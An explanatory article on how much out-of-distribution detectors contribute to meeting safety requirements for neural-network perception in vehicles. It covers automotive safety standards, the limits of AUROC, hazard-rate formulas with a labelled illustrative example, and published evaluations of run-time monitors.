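# How much out-of-distribution detection contributes to meeting safety requirements for machine learning in vehicles

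## What the detector does and what the safety requirement asks

Out-of-distribution (OoD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. In a road vehicle, the model is usually a neural network that turns camera images into a list of objects or a labelled map of the scene. The OoD detector is an additional component that scores how much an input differs from the training data and rejects the input when the score passes a threshold. Engineers want a detector because a network trained on a fixed set of classes returns its most probable class for every image, including images of things that belong to none of the classes. An alarm in those cases could be very useful, and safety engineers would like to count it when they argue that the network meets its safety requirements, but nobody has established how much it should count.

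### One case, from safety goal to fallback

Suppose a driverless shuttle on town streets uses a network to draw a box around every pedestrian in its forward camera's images, and its planning software brakes for the boxes. The engineers trained the network on pictures of people standing, walking, running and pushing prams. One wet evening, somebody crosses the road on a mobility scooter under a plastic rain canopy, which is unlike anything in the training images.

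The manufacturer's safety goal for the whole vehicle is that the shuttle must not hit people who cross its path. From that goal, the engineers have derived a requirement on the network alone. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, quotes an example of such a requirement from Gauerhof and colleagues, which says that in a video sequence, the network should not miss any object it ought to detect in more than one frame out of five. The network draws no box around the scooter for eight frames in a row. This breaks the requirement, and the shuttle keeps its speed because the planner has nothing to brake for. This is a hazardous failure, meaning a network error that could lead to harm in the driving situation where it occurs. If the scooter were parked behind a fence, the same miss would still break the requirement but would endanger no one.

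Meanwhile, the detector scores the same frames. If the canopy pushes the score over the threshold, the detector sends the planner an alarm, and the shuttle falls back to slowing down, using radar or lidar instead of the camera, or stopping.

This helps only if the alarm comes early enough for the shuttle to brake and the reaction suits the traffic, since a hard stop can cause the next car to hit the shuttle from behind. The score also has to rise in the first place, which is far from certain. Suppose the training images include hundreds of parked motorcycles under tarpaulins. The canopy then has a familiar texture and outline, although a person under a canopy means something quite different for the planner. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, uses the term "feature gap" for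 cases where two things differ widely in meaning but their image features barely differ. The result also depends on whether the detector scores whole images, single pixels or the boxes that the network draws. A missed person has no box, so a detector that scores only boxes cannot flag that person.

### Where the requirement comes from

The shuttle's requirement comes from a hazard analysis. Henriksson describes the procedure, which is set out in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. Engineers list the hazards that a system could cause and rate each one for severity (how bad the harm would be), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether someone could still avert the harm). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D requiring the most stringent measures. For the shuttle, failing to brake for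 a person in the road would be rated at or near D, because the harm can be fatal, people cross all day, and no driver is ready to step in.

Engineers derive the safety goal from the hazard, then analyse how each component could contribute to that hazard. According to Hodge and colleagues, this analysis turns system-level requirements into component-level ones, so the pedestrian network, the planner and the brakes each get their own safety requirements. For the network, this means a tolerable rate of misses under stated conditions. Those conditions come from the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the automated function should work. For the shuttle, that could be certain streets, speeds up to 30 km/h, and rain up to some intensity.

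Then the engineers have to show that the network meets the requirement. They document how they gathered the data and trained the model, and independent testers test it with images not used in training. All of this goes into a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application and context (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*). Hodge and colleagues also want the vehicle to keep checking during operation that it meets its requirements, and to log any violation that would invalidate the safety case.

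Verification is the weak point in this chain for a neural network. Engineers can check conventional software against a specification, but Henriksson points out that nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian is, so the evidence consists of error rates on whatever test images the team has. The software part of ISO 26262 lists 75 techniques for reducing risk, and at ASIL D roughly two in three of them either do not apply to machine learning or need adapting. One of these is fault injection, in which testers deliberately corrupt a value and observe how the program responds. Because a network can have millions of parameters, corrupting one at random reveals almost nothing about its robustness.

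Suppose tests show that the network misses people twice as often as its requirement allows. The engineers can improve the network, narrow the operational design domain (ODD), or argue that the detector and the fallback together catch at least half of the dangerous misses without adding comparable danger. To support that argument, they need a figure for the detector's contribution, which is how much it and the fallback reduce the rate of hazardous events after counting the hazards they add.

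### The standards and the UN rules in 2026

Four documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) bear on the shuttle, and all four are under revision.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and excludes their nominal performance. The current edition dates from 2018, and the draft of the next edition keeps this scope (ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, opened for ballot on 14 October 2026). A camera with a broken cable is within scope. The pedestrian network that fails to detect the scooter has not malfunctioned in this sense, because every computation ran as designed, so a run-time check for faults would not flag the error.

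ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), addresses such cases. It defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which may lie in the specification or in the performance of a component. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are safe. Engineers then try to reduce the unsafe scenarios, above all the unknown ones. The scooter under its canopy was an unknown unsafe scenario until that wet evening. Henriksson counts 103 methods in the standard, 47 for finding insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse and 56 for verification and for judging the remaining risk. The standard's remedies include improving the function, restricting its performance and adding redundancy, and a run-time detector with a fallback could serve the last two. The 2022 edition is still in force; ISO began studying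 a working draft of its successor on 3 July 2026.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, addresses undesired vehicle behaviour caused by errors or insufficient outputs of AI components. Of the four documents, it treats run-time monitoring of AI most directly. According to Chen and colleagues, its safety lifecycle includes monitoring the AI's behaviour and performance while the vehicle drives, along with continued learning from real-world data. Its stated scope excludes the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO decided in February 2026 to revise it and on 7 October registered two parts of a full standard to follow it, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* on definitions and a second part on general requirements. A technical report that the committee began in June, ISO's *Methods and metrics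 for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, may matter more for OoD detectors. Its title suggests that the committee considers the choice of metrics unsettled.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, is the broadest of the four. It gives guidance on design, verification, validation and operation for automated driving at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over on request, and level 4, where the system handles its own fallback. It replaced a 2020 technical report, and ISO has already marked it for revision. It covers field monitoring with data collection and has an annex on AI safety. It defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which the user or the system may bring the vehicle when a trip cannot or should not continue, and fallback, in the strict sense, as the response to either a system failure that affects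 driving performance or an exit from the ODD. An OoD alarm does not fit this definition of fallback well. The shuttle was on an approved street in permitted rain and no part had failed, yet the engineers would want it to react. Hodge and colleagues use "fallback" more loosely, for any safe strategy with reduced performance that an alarm triggers, and most work on detectors does the same.

On 24 June 2026 the vehicle-standards forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The proposal behind them, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, validate the vehicle in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, document a safety case, and keep monitoring and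 reporting after deployment. UNECE (2026) also records late changes to the fallback and data-recording requirements in a parallel regulation, UN Regulation No. 185. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the January draft, emphasises that the text relies on the safety case and prescribes no single performance metric. The manufacturer of the shuttle is therefore responsible for stating what an OoD detector is for and supporting that claim with evidence.

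### How a score becomes an alarm

Every OoD detector computes a score $s(x)$ for an input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. If $s(x) > \tau$, the detector rejects the input; otherwise the vehicle uses the network's output. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores, and three recur throughout the literature on road vehicles.

Softmax confidence flags an input as suspect when the highest probability the network assigns to any class is low. A Mahalanobis distance measures how far the network's internal features for an input lie from the average features of the predicted class in training, scaled by how much that class normally varies: $\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)}$, where $f(x)$ are the features, $\mu_c$ the class average and $\Sigma$ the covariance. An autoencoder is a second network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Because it has learned only from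 training images, a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests unfamiliar content. The pedestrian braking system SMIRK uses this kind of detector.

The three methods differ in how much they depend on the network they are meant to check. Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which are part of the model, from wrappers, which put a secondary algorithm around it. Softmax confidence is a filter. It takes almost no computation, but its quality depends on the network's, and a network that misclassifies the scooter can still assign the wrong answer a high score. A separately trained autoencoder can provide a more independent check, but it needs extra computation, and time is short in a moving vehicle. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times and even fewer report the worst case.

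A true alarm is an alarm on an unfamiliar input, and a false alarm is one on a familiar input. The literature calls them true and false positives. Henriksson notes that "positive" here means an input that the detector ought to reject, but the comparison with SOTIF in the same thesis treats safe scenarios as the positives, so the meaning depends on the passage. Lowering the threshold produces more of both kinds of alarm. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input above a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 0.5 for a detector that scores inputs at random and 1 for a perfect detector.

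Researchers like the AUROC because they don't have to choose a threshold to calculate it, but a detector in a vehicle needs one. Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the low false alarm rates that passengers would tolerate. At ten frames a second, a false alarm rate of 1% per frame produces 360 false alarms an hour. The shuttle could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but the benefit is limited because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a detector that is wrong about one will probably be wrong about the next. Waiting also leaves less distance for braking.

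Hodge and colleagues therefore ask for testable detector requirements, in the form of a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%. They judge that in a safety-critical application a low rate of missed OoD inputs matters more than a high AUROC, but warn that too many false alarms would slow the system down and reduce operators' trust in it. They do not specify X and Y, which would have to come from the shuttle's hazard analysis because the machine-learning metrics cannot determine them.

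### Unfamiliar inputs inside and outside the design domain

An input can be out of bounds in ways other than being unlike the training data, which is what "unfamiliar" has meant so far. Hodge and colleagues draw the possible inputs as nested regions. The largest, W, is everything the vehicle could encounter. W contains C, the ODD, and C contains M, the part of the ODD that the model covers. M contains patches, labelled B, where the model is still wrong. Their running example is a traffic-sign detector.

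A Chinese traffic sign in front of a car built for Europe is outside the car's operational design domain (ODD), so the safety case does not cover it. A detector that flags the sign serves the purpose described in the ISO definition of fallback, under which a vehicle that has left its ODD should bring itself to a safe state.

A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside the ODD, but the training data cover that part of the ODD poorly. The same is true of the rain canopy. The allocated requirement applies in full, because the manufacturer has declared that the vehicle can handle these streets in this weather. An alarm may prevent a collision, but it does not make the network meet its requirement, and a shuttle that stops for every unusual pedestrian also fails at its task.

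The patches labelled B contain inputs that the training data cover but the network has learned badly. In the example, the developers tuned the training for the best overall score, and the model never learned one particular sign. A detector that compares inputs with the training data may not flag that sign, because the sign is in the data. Hodge and colleagues mention that engineers can tailor a wrapper to catch familiar inputs that lead to wrong outputs, which is a different task called out-of-model-scope detection.

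Poor coverage and bad learning are harder to separate in practice than in the drawing. Elsewhere in the review, Hodge and colleagues attribute the B patches to both gaps in the training data and failures of learning, and an engineer looking at a missed sign often cannot tell which caused it. The review also counts both kinds of region as OoD with respect to the model, although only one kind has to contain inputs that look unfamiliar. The distinction matters for a safety case because a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would prevent few of the shuttle's dangerous misses if most of them involve ordinary pedestrians whom the network handles badly. A vehicle can also meet something new and drive past it safely, and Hodge and colleagues criticise authors who equate OoD with unsafe.

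### Release, design domain and run time

The shuttle case shows the detector in use on the road. Henriksson, Ursing and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle*, propose that it can also help earlier, and describe three uses.

The detector can serve as a release criterion. Before launch, engineers run it on new recordings from the shuttle's streets and count how often it flags something as novel. A high count means that the training data do not yet represent those streets and the software is not ready. A low count is harder to interpret, because an insensitive detector would also produce one. The criterion therefore needs separate evidence that the detector responds to the things that matter. Hodge and colleagues, who take up the idea, include the accuracy of detection as well as its frequency.

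The detector can also guide how engineers choose and extend the ODD. They label the recordings that set off alarms and use them to retrain the network. After the wet evening, they would collect pictures of canopied scooters, and if those were hard to find, they could bar the shuttle from operating in heavy rain until they had enough. According to Hodge and colleagues, safety engineers who find weakly covered areas currently do something similar, refining the requirements or reducing the scope of the ODD.

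Finally, a sequence of novel inputs at run time should lead the vehicle to consider reaching a minimal risk condition. A single odd frame is not enough, and the vehicle only has to consider stopping, which leaves room for a milder reaction. Only this use intervenes in a dangerous situation while it is happening. The other two reduce the risk beforehand by changing the network or the places where it drives. A detector that is too slow or too prone to false alarms for run-time use could still be valuable in development. A manufacturer that credits the same detector in several places in a safety case would have to avoid counting one benefit twice.

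All of this is a proposal that Henriksson, Ursing and colleagues worked out in workshops across companies. They describe potential contributions but report no measured fall in hazardous events. The Swedish research project behind the paper ran from 2021 to 2023. According to its summary, Vinnova's *SALIENCE4CAV*, the project developed methods mainly at a theoretical level, in some cases with support from simulations.

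### The gap between metrics and vehicle safety

In the same paper, Henriksson, Ursing and colleagues see a knowledge gap in how the quality methods and metrics of machine learning can help to satisfy vehicle-level safety requirements. They wrote this before ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 appeared. Two years after that paper, Hodge and colleagues reviewed a far larger body of work and came to much the same view. They object that some researchers judge how safely a system will operate from the recall or accuracy of its OoD detector, when even a system that performs correctly 99% of the time can cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. By their account, most research examines how OoD data affect the machine-learning component but doesn't follow those effects through to the behaviour of the vehicle. They also found only limited work on verifying OoD detectors in safety-critical domains.

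The shuttle example shows why better detectors alone will not meet the safety requirement. An AUROC of 0.95 on a public image dataset measures how well the detector separates two sets of images. The manufacturer needs to know several things that this score does not measure: how often people under rain canopies, and everything else missing from the data, appear in front of the shuttle, how many of them the network misses, how many of those misses trigger an alarm in time, and how the braking affects the traffic behind.

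## How the contribution to safety can be defined and calculated

An OoD detector's contribution to safety is $\Lambda_0-\Lambda_1$, where $\Lambda_0$ is the number of hazardous events per hour of driving without the detector and $\Lambda_1$ is the number with it. Everything else has to stay the same, including the vehicle, the streets, the weather, the traffic, the planning software and the version of the neural network. For the shuttle, "without" means that the planner never receives an alarm and always acts on the network's boxes.

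If the shuttle already has a radar brake, both rates should include the brake's effect, so that the detector's contribution covers only events that the brake would not have prevented. The difference can also be negative, because a detector that often stops the shuttle unnecessarily may cause more collisions from behind than it prevents in front.

Outside a simulator, nobody can repeat a trip in identical traffic while changing only the detector, and hazardous events are too rare to count in an ordinary road test. Engineers can instead measure the parts of $\Lambda_1$ and combine them, although the parts are harder to separate than they seem.

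### The remaining hazard rate

Let $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_U$ be the hourly rates of hazardous failures on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The eight frames in which the network overlooked the canopied scooter count as one failure. Assume that without a detector every hazardous failure becomes a hazardous event, so the rate of hazardous events is $\Lambda_0=\lambda_F+\lambda_U$.

The detector raises an alarm in time for a share $d_U$ of the hazardous failures on unfamiliar inputs. It misses the rest, which leaves $\lambda_U(1-d_U)$ events per hour. After an alarm, the fallback averts the harm with probability $r$, so a further $\lambda_U d_U(1-r)$ events per hour remain. With the detector, the total rate is $\lambda_U(1-d_U r)$.

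The same reasoning gives $\lambda_F(1-d_F r)$ for familiar inputs. The detection rate $d_F$ will be low if the detector responds only to unfamiliarity, and at $d_F=0$ all failures on familiar inputs remain.

Finally, the detector creates hazards of its own. If it raises $a$ unneeded alarms per hour and the vehicle's reaction to one of them leads to a hazardous event with probability $q$, this adds $aq$. An unneeded alarm is any alarm when no hazardous failure is under way. That includes every false alarm, but also alarms on unfamiliar things that the network handles correctly. If the network had drawn a good box around the scooter, an alarm would count as a success in an OoD benchmark, and the shuttle would still have braked harder than it needed to. Altogether:

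$$\Lambda_1=\lambda_F(1-d_F r)+\lambda_U(1-d_U r)+aq$$

The numbers in the following example are illustrative and describe no real vehicle. Hazardous failures occur at $10^{-5}$ per hour on unfamiliar inputs and $10^{-6}$ per hour on familiar ones, so $\Lambda_0=1.1\times10^{-5}$. The detector catches 90% of the failures on unfamiliar inputs and none of the others. The fallback succeeds in 95% of alarms, and false alarms add $10^{-7}$ hazardous events per hour. Then

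$$\Lambda_1=10^{-6}+10^{-5}(1-0.9\times0.95)+10^{-7}=2.55\times10^{-6}$$

Out-of-distribution detection contributes a reduction in the failure rate of $8.45\times10^{-6}$ per hour, or 77%. Of the remaining $2.55\times10^{-6}$ per hour, failures on familiar inputs account for $10^{-6}$, failures on unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses for another $10^{-6}$, unsuccessful fallbacks for $4.5\times10^{-7}$ and false alarms for $10^{-7}$.

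Changing one assumption at a time moves the result a lot:

| Change to the illustrative example | Remaining rate per hour | Compared with no detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.55\times10^{-6}$ | −77% |
| Detector catches every failure on unfamiliar inputs | $1.6\times10^{-6}$ | −85% |
| Fallback succeeds in only 50% of alarms | $6.6\times10^{-6}$ | −40% |
| The two failure rates swap places | $1.02\times10^{-5}$ | −7% |
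| Unneeded alarms add $10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-7}$ | $1.245\times10^{-5}$ | +13% |

Suppose the safety requirement allows $10^{-6}$ hazardous events per hour. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would only reduce the rate to $1.6\times10^{-6}$, which is too high. If the fallback were also perfect and false alarms were harmless, the rate would fall to exactly $10^{-6}$, leaving no margin, because the failures on familiar inputs would remain. The engineers would have to improve the network on familiar inputs or find a detector that also catches errors there. With the original fallback, a detector that is perfect on unfamiliar inputs would also have to catch at least 63% of the hazardous failures on familiar inputs to meet the requirement.

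With the same detector and fallback, swapping the two failure rates reduces the benefit from 77% to 7%, because the network then fails mostly on ordinary scenes.

Real values for $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_U$ are hard to obtain, because an error rate on test images also counts harmless errors. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of run-time monitors, calls the effect of perception errors on the safety of the whole system "an unsolved problem".

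### Why the detection rate belongs to one network

The formula looks as if one team could measure the network's failure rate and another the detector's detection rate, and then multiply. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, worked out why this goes wrong for any program with a separate error checker. Both the failure rate and the detection rate vary with the situation, and they may vary together. If $\lambda$ and $d$ are the two rates in a given situation and the bars are averages over all driving, the rate of missed failures is

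$$\overline{\lambda(1-d)}=\bar\lambda(1-\bar d)-\mathrm{Cov}(\lambda,d)$$

The covariance is negative when the detector is weakest where the network fails most. Suppose the shuttle spends half its hours in dry weather, with $10^{-6}$ hazardous failures per hour, and half in rain, with $9\times10^{-6}$. The detector catches 90% of the failures in dry weather and 50% in rain, so it misses 30% on average over driving time. Multiplying this by the average failure rate gives $1.5\times10^{-6}$ missed failures per hour. The correct figure is $2.3\times10^{-6}$, because nine in ten failures happen in rain. If the two detection rates were swapped, the correct figure would be $0.7\times10^{-6}$. Popov and Strigini point out that nobody knows the sign of the covariance in advance, so the product of the averages can't be relied on as an upper or lower bound.

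To avoid this problem, the formula weights the detection rate by failures rather than driving time, defining $d_U$ as a share of hazardous failures. But the detection rate then has meaning only for a particular network. Similarly, Popov and Strigini object to measuring a checker on artificially injected faults because its detection rate on real faults could, in principle, be anything from 0 to 1. The same problem arises when testers paste unusual objects into road scenes and apply the results to real driving.

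Retraining the network can therefore invalidate a detection rate that was correct when measured. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, produced such a case in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive and saved it at five stages. Each version attempted 2,400 trips without a monitor, each ending in a crash or at the destination. They then replayed the trips with a monitor that searched lidar data for obstacles and could brake during the last two seconds before the recorded crash. The car's crash rate is the network's own crash rate times one minus the share of crashes that the monitor prevents. The same calculation applies to an OoD detector, although this monitor is not one. In the formula, that share is $d\times r$. Terrosi and colleagues call it "coverage", which in machine learning more often means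 the share of outputs a system accepts.

Between the second version and the fifth, the network's crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre in the lightest traffic. The monitor also prevented a smaller share of those crashes, 57% instead of 76%, because the fifth version had learned to avoid the kinds of crash that the monitor was good at preventing. With the monitor on, the car crashed slightly more often with the fifth version than with the second, 0.125 times per kilometre against 0.120. Averaged over four levels of traffic, the rate with the monitor on rose from 0.154 to 0.174. An engineer who had reused the second version's share for the fifth would have predicted an average of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

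The simulated cars drove very badly, and Terrosi and colleagues present the numbers only to show that the effect can occur. Their replay method also left out crashes caused by false alarms, so it covers the first two terms of the formula but not the third. Still, a manufacturer that updates its network every few weeks would have to measure the detector again after each update.

### Why AUROC does not supply the missing quantities

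In addition to the failure rates, the formula requires the detection rate for hazardous failures, the time left to react, the success rate of the fallback and the number of alarms per hour, none of which AUROC measures.

The detection rate gives every unfamiliar input the same weight, whether or not the network fails on it. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 unfamiliar images, the detector flags 950 of them, and the network makes a hazardous error on only 50. If those 50 are the images the detector misses, it has found 95% of the unfamiliar images but none of the hazardous failures.

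The AUROC is a poor guide to performance at low false alarm rates, as *Online Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2020) also points out for its own field. For example, a detector might have an AUROC of 0.95, with scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs that follow normal distributions of equal width. A threshold that catches 90% of the unfamiliar inputs would then reject about 15% of the familiar ones. If the engineers allow only one familiar frame in 10,000 to trigger an alarm, the same detector catches about 8% of the unfamiliar inputs. To catch 90% at that false alarm rate, it would need an AUROC of about 0.9998.

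Measured results also show that monitors with the same AUROC can differ in how many misses they catch. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built a monitor that reads the internal activations of a lidar object detector and predicts whether the detector has missed a road user in the corridor ahead. The best configuration had an AUROC of 0.704, and at the threshold that caught 95% of the frames with a miss, it also flagged 76% of the frames without one. A second configuration had an AUROC of 0.697 both with six past frames and with eight. At the default threshold, however, the six-frame version caught 61% of the frames with a miss, while the eight-frame version caught 48% and raised fewer false alarms.

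It is more useful to report the detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, as Hodge and colleagues ask. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026), a paper on monitoring vehicle fleets, reports that its method detects 52.9% of anomalies at a false positive rate of 5% and 23.4% at 1%. But these figures are shares of anomalies, and the formula requires the share of hazardous failures that are detected.

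The AUROC doesn't take into account when an alarm comes. *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions* (Si, Krini et al.) gives braking distances of 10 m at 30 km/h and 29 m at 50 km/h. If the scooter comes into view 20 m ahead of a shuttle doing 30 km/h, the shuttle has 10 m to spare, which it covers in 1.2 seconds. At ten frames a second, the alarm has to come within the first 12 frames. Alarm logic that waits for five suspicious frames in a row uses up nearly half of them. If the shuttle is doing 50 km/h and the scooter comes into view 30 m ahead, the margin is less than one frame. A benchmark will still count a correct alarm that comes later than this, but the alarm adds nothing to $d_U$ if braking is the only fallback. *MarMot* (2023) tested several run-time monitors on a small rover and found that their performance on external anomalies dropped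 significantly once the study allowed for even a small delay.

According to Ferreira and colleagues, the usual fallbacks for vision-based systems are handing control back to a human and emergency braking. They warn that handing back control can be hazardous when the reaction has to be fast, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. So $r$ depends on the road and on what other vehicles are doing.

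The share of collisions prevented can vary widely even within one simulator. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) attached a collision monitor to a neural network that plans the car's path from sensor data, and let the monitor trigger full braking in staged dangerous situations. Braking cut the collision rate from 36.6% to 0.6% for stationary obstacles, from 70.0% to 14.8% for road users coming from the side, and from 85.2% to 55.6% for those approaching head-on. These relative reductions, which range from about 98% down to 35%, depend on both detection and braking, so they correspond to $d\times r$ and not to $r$ alone. A single value for the whole design domain would depend largely on how often each situation occurs there.

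### From frames to hours

A camera running at ten frames a second delivers 36,000 frames an hour. One common metric that Ferreira and colleagues list is the detection rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of valid inputs. On the shuttle, a threshold that rejects the other 5% would flag 1,800 frames an hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 36 frames an hour, and 0.01% would flag 3.6. For one flagged frame in 100 hours of driving, the rate has to be about 3 in 10 million.

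Given these figures, the $10^{-7}$ for false alarms in the worked example looks demanding. If one unneeded alarm in 10,000 led to a hazardous event, the shuttle could have at most one unneeded alarm per 1,000 hours. If it had one every hour, at most one in 10 million could lead to a hazardous event.

However, multiplying by 36,000 gives the number of flagged frames in an hour, while passengers experience stops. Thirty-six flagged frames could be 36 separate jolts, or a single reaction lasting 3.6 seconds because the shuttle drove past an odd shop window. Flagged frames come in runs because neighbouring frames are so alike. The number of alarms is the number of flagged frames divided by the average length of a run, which can't be measured from a shuffled collection of still images. The monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps, at ten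 steps a second. That makes 144 to 360 flagged steps an hour, but we can't tell from the published rates how many separate brakings those would be.

Similarity between frames also spoils the calculation for detections. Si and colleagues give an example in which a pedestrian detector has a score of 90.2% and the system accepts a detection if it appears in at least two of three frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of at least two successes is

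$$0.902^3+3\times0.902^2\times0.098=0.973$$

The calculation explicitly assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but consecutive frames from a moving car don't meet this assumption. In the extreme case, where the detector gets all three frames right or all three wrong, the vote changes nothing and the figure stays at 90.2%. That figure is also an average precision, which summarizes performance over many thresholds, and not the probability of detecting a person in a frame. Applied to an OoD detector with a 1% false alarm rate, the same vote would cut the 360 flagged frames an hour to about 11 if errors were independent, but would leave all 360 in the extreme case. The effect on real video lies somewhere between these two cases, and only tests on continuous recordings can measure it.

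Xiong and colleagues avoid the problem by counting episodes, so that false alarms and detections are both numbers of events, as the formula requires. They treat an unbroken run of flagged frames as one alarm, and call it false if no collision course occurs during the run or in the three seconds after it. A run of frames in which the planned path comes within a metre of another road user counts as one collision episode. The monitor detects the episode if it raises an alarm at any time from three seconds before the episode starts until it ends.

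A monitor with a good AUROC can still miss many collisions when its false alarms are limited per unit of time. Xiong and colleagues' better monitor reached an AUROC of about 0.90 with all four planning networks on recorded drives from the public dataset nuScenes. With the threshold set for one false alarm every two minutes, it detected between 34% and 54% of the collision episodes. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. Xiong and colleagues consider rates like one false alarm per hour relevant for deployment, but they could not test that rate because the validation recordings last only 50 minutes. The monitor predicts collisions rather than detecting unfamiliar inputs, so the method of counting carries over to OoD detectors but the numbers don't.

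### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines the contribution by comparing a system with and without its monitor. This definition works for cars, drones and image classifiers because the user chooses how to score harm.

It starts with two scores for each moment of a trip, one for safety and one for progress with the mission. Adding up the scores from the next time step to the end of the trip gives a safety return $R^{S}$ and a mission return $R^{M}$. The definitions compare three systems: the network $f$ by itself, the network with its monitor $(f,m)$, and an ideal network $f^*$ that never errs. With $p(x)$ for how likely an input $x$ is within the operational design domain $D$, they are:

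$$\text{Safety gain}=\int_D p(x)\left[R^{S}_{(f,m)}(x)-R^{S}_{f}(x)\right]dx$$

$$\text{Residual hazard}=\int_D p(x)\left[R^{S}_{f^*}(x)-R^{S}_{(f,m)}(x)\right]dx$$

$$\text{Availability cost}=\int_D p(x)\left[R^{M}_{f}(x)-R^{M}_{(f,m)}(x)\right]dx$$

Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the progress that the system loses because of the monitor. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network without a monitor. All three measures are integrals that nobody can evaluate for real traffic, so Guerin and colleagues replace them with averages over a labelled test set and approximate the returns. The accuracy of these averages depends on how closely the test set matches the design domain.

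The hazard-rate formula is the special case in which the safety return is minus the number of hazardous events in an hour of driving and the ideal network causes none. Safety gain is then $\Lambda_0-\Lambda_1$ and residual hazard is $\Lambda_1$. In the worked example they are $8.45\times10^{-6}$ and $2.55\times10^{-6}$, which sum to $\Lambda_0=1.1\times10^{-5}$. The formula has no term for availability cost, which must be measured separately because a shuttle that never drove would have no residual hazard. An unneeded stop therefore counts twice, in $aq$ for the harm it may do and in availability cost for the delay. If the shuttle stopped needlessly once an hour for 30 seconds, it would lose 0.8% of its driving time.

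One of the examples in Guerin and colleagues' paper is close to the shuttle's situation. In CARLA, a car drives along a city street and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. An off-the-shelf object detector looks for pedestrians, and the car brakes when a box overlaps a danger zone in front of it. The monitor stops the car if the image contrast falls too low or if boxes appear implausibly from one frame to the next. The team ran the scene 53 times while disturbing the camera image with smoke, rain, sun flare, missing pixels and other faults, and scored the same monitor in two ways:

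| How Guerin and colleagues score the monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By network errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| By accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor seems to remove three quarters of the hazard with little loss of availability when it is scored by network errors. When it is scored by accidents, it prevents half of them, but the car loses 80% of its running time. Availability differs so much because a needless alarm loses only one frame in the first scoring, whereas in the second it stops the car for the rest of the run, so a single needless alarm early on can lose nearly all of that run's running time.

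The example is small. About 15% of the 53 runs, or roughly eight, would have ended in an accident, so "half" means about four. It also favours the monitor because the simulated car stops instantly, so the time left to react doesn't matter. The monitor checks image contrast and the plausibility of boxes, so the result isn't direct evidence about OoD detectors. But it does show that the choice of score can reverse the assessment of a monitor whose behaviour hasn't changed.

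Other researchers have since used the three measures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them to compare run-time monitors for a car's perception system. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies them to a network that guides aircraft landings by camera, with an OoD detector among three monitors. Without monitors, the residual hazard is 0.202, because the network makes an error on about one image in five. Together, the three monitors reject about half of the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3. These results are per image, like the first row of the table above. To convert them into a hazard rate, the developers would need to know which of those errors endanger the aircraft, how many occur in an hour of operation, and what the aircraft does when a monitor rejects an image on the final approach.

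## Tests on recorded road images

Using recorded images is the cheapest way to test an OoD detector. Engineers run the network and the detector over a labelled dataset, count what the detector rejects, and compare the network's output with the labels. They can then calculate the false alarm rate per frame or per pixel, and the share of network errors that the detector catches. This method does not test the fallback, because no vehicle reacts to the detector's output.

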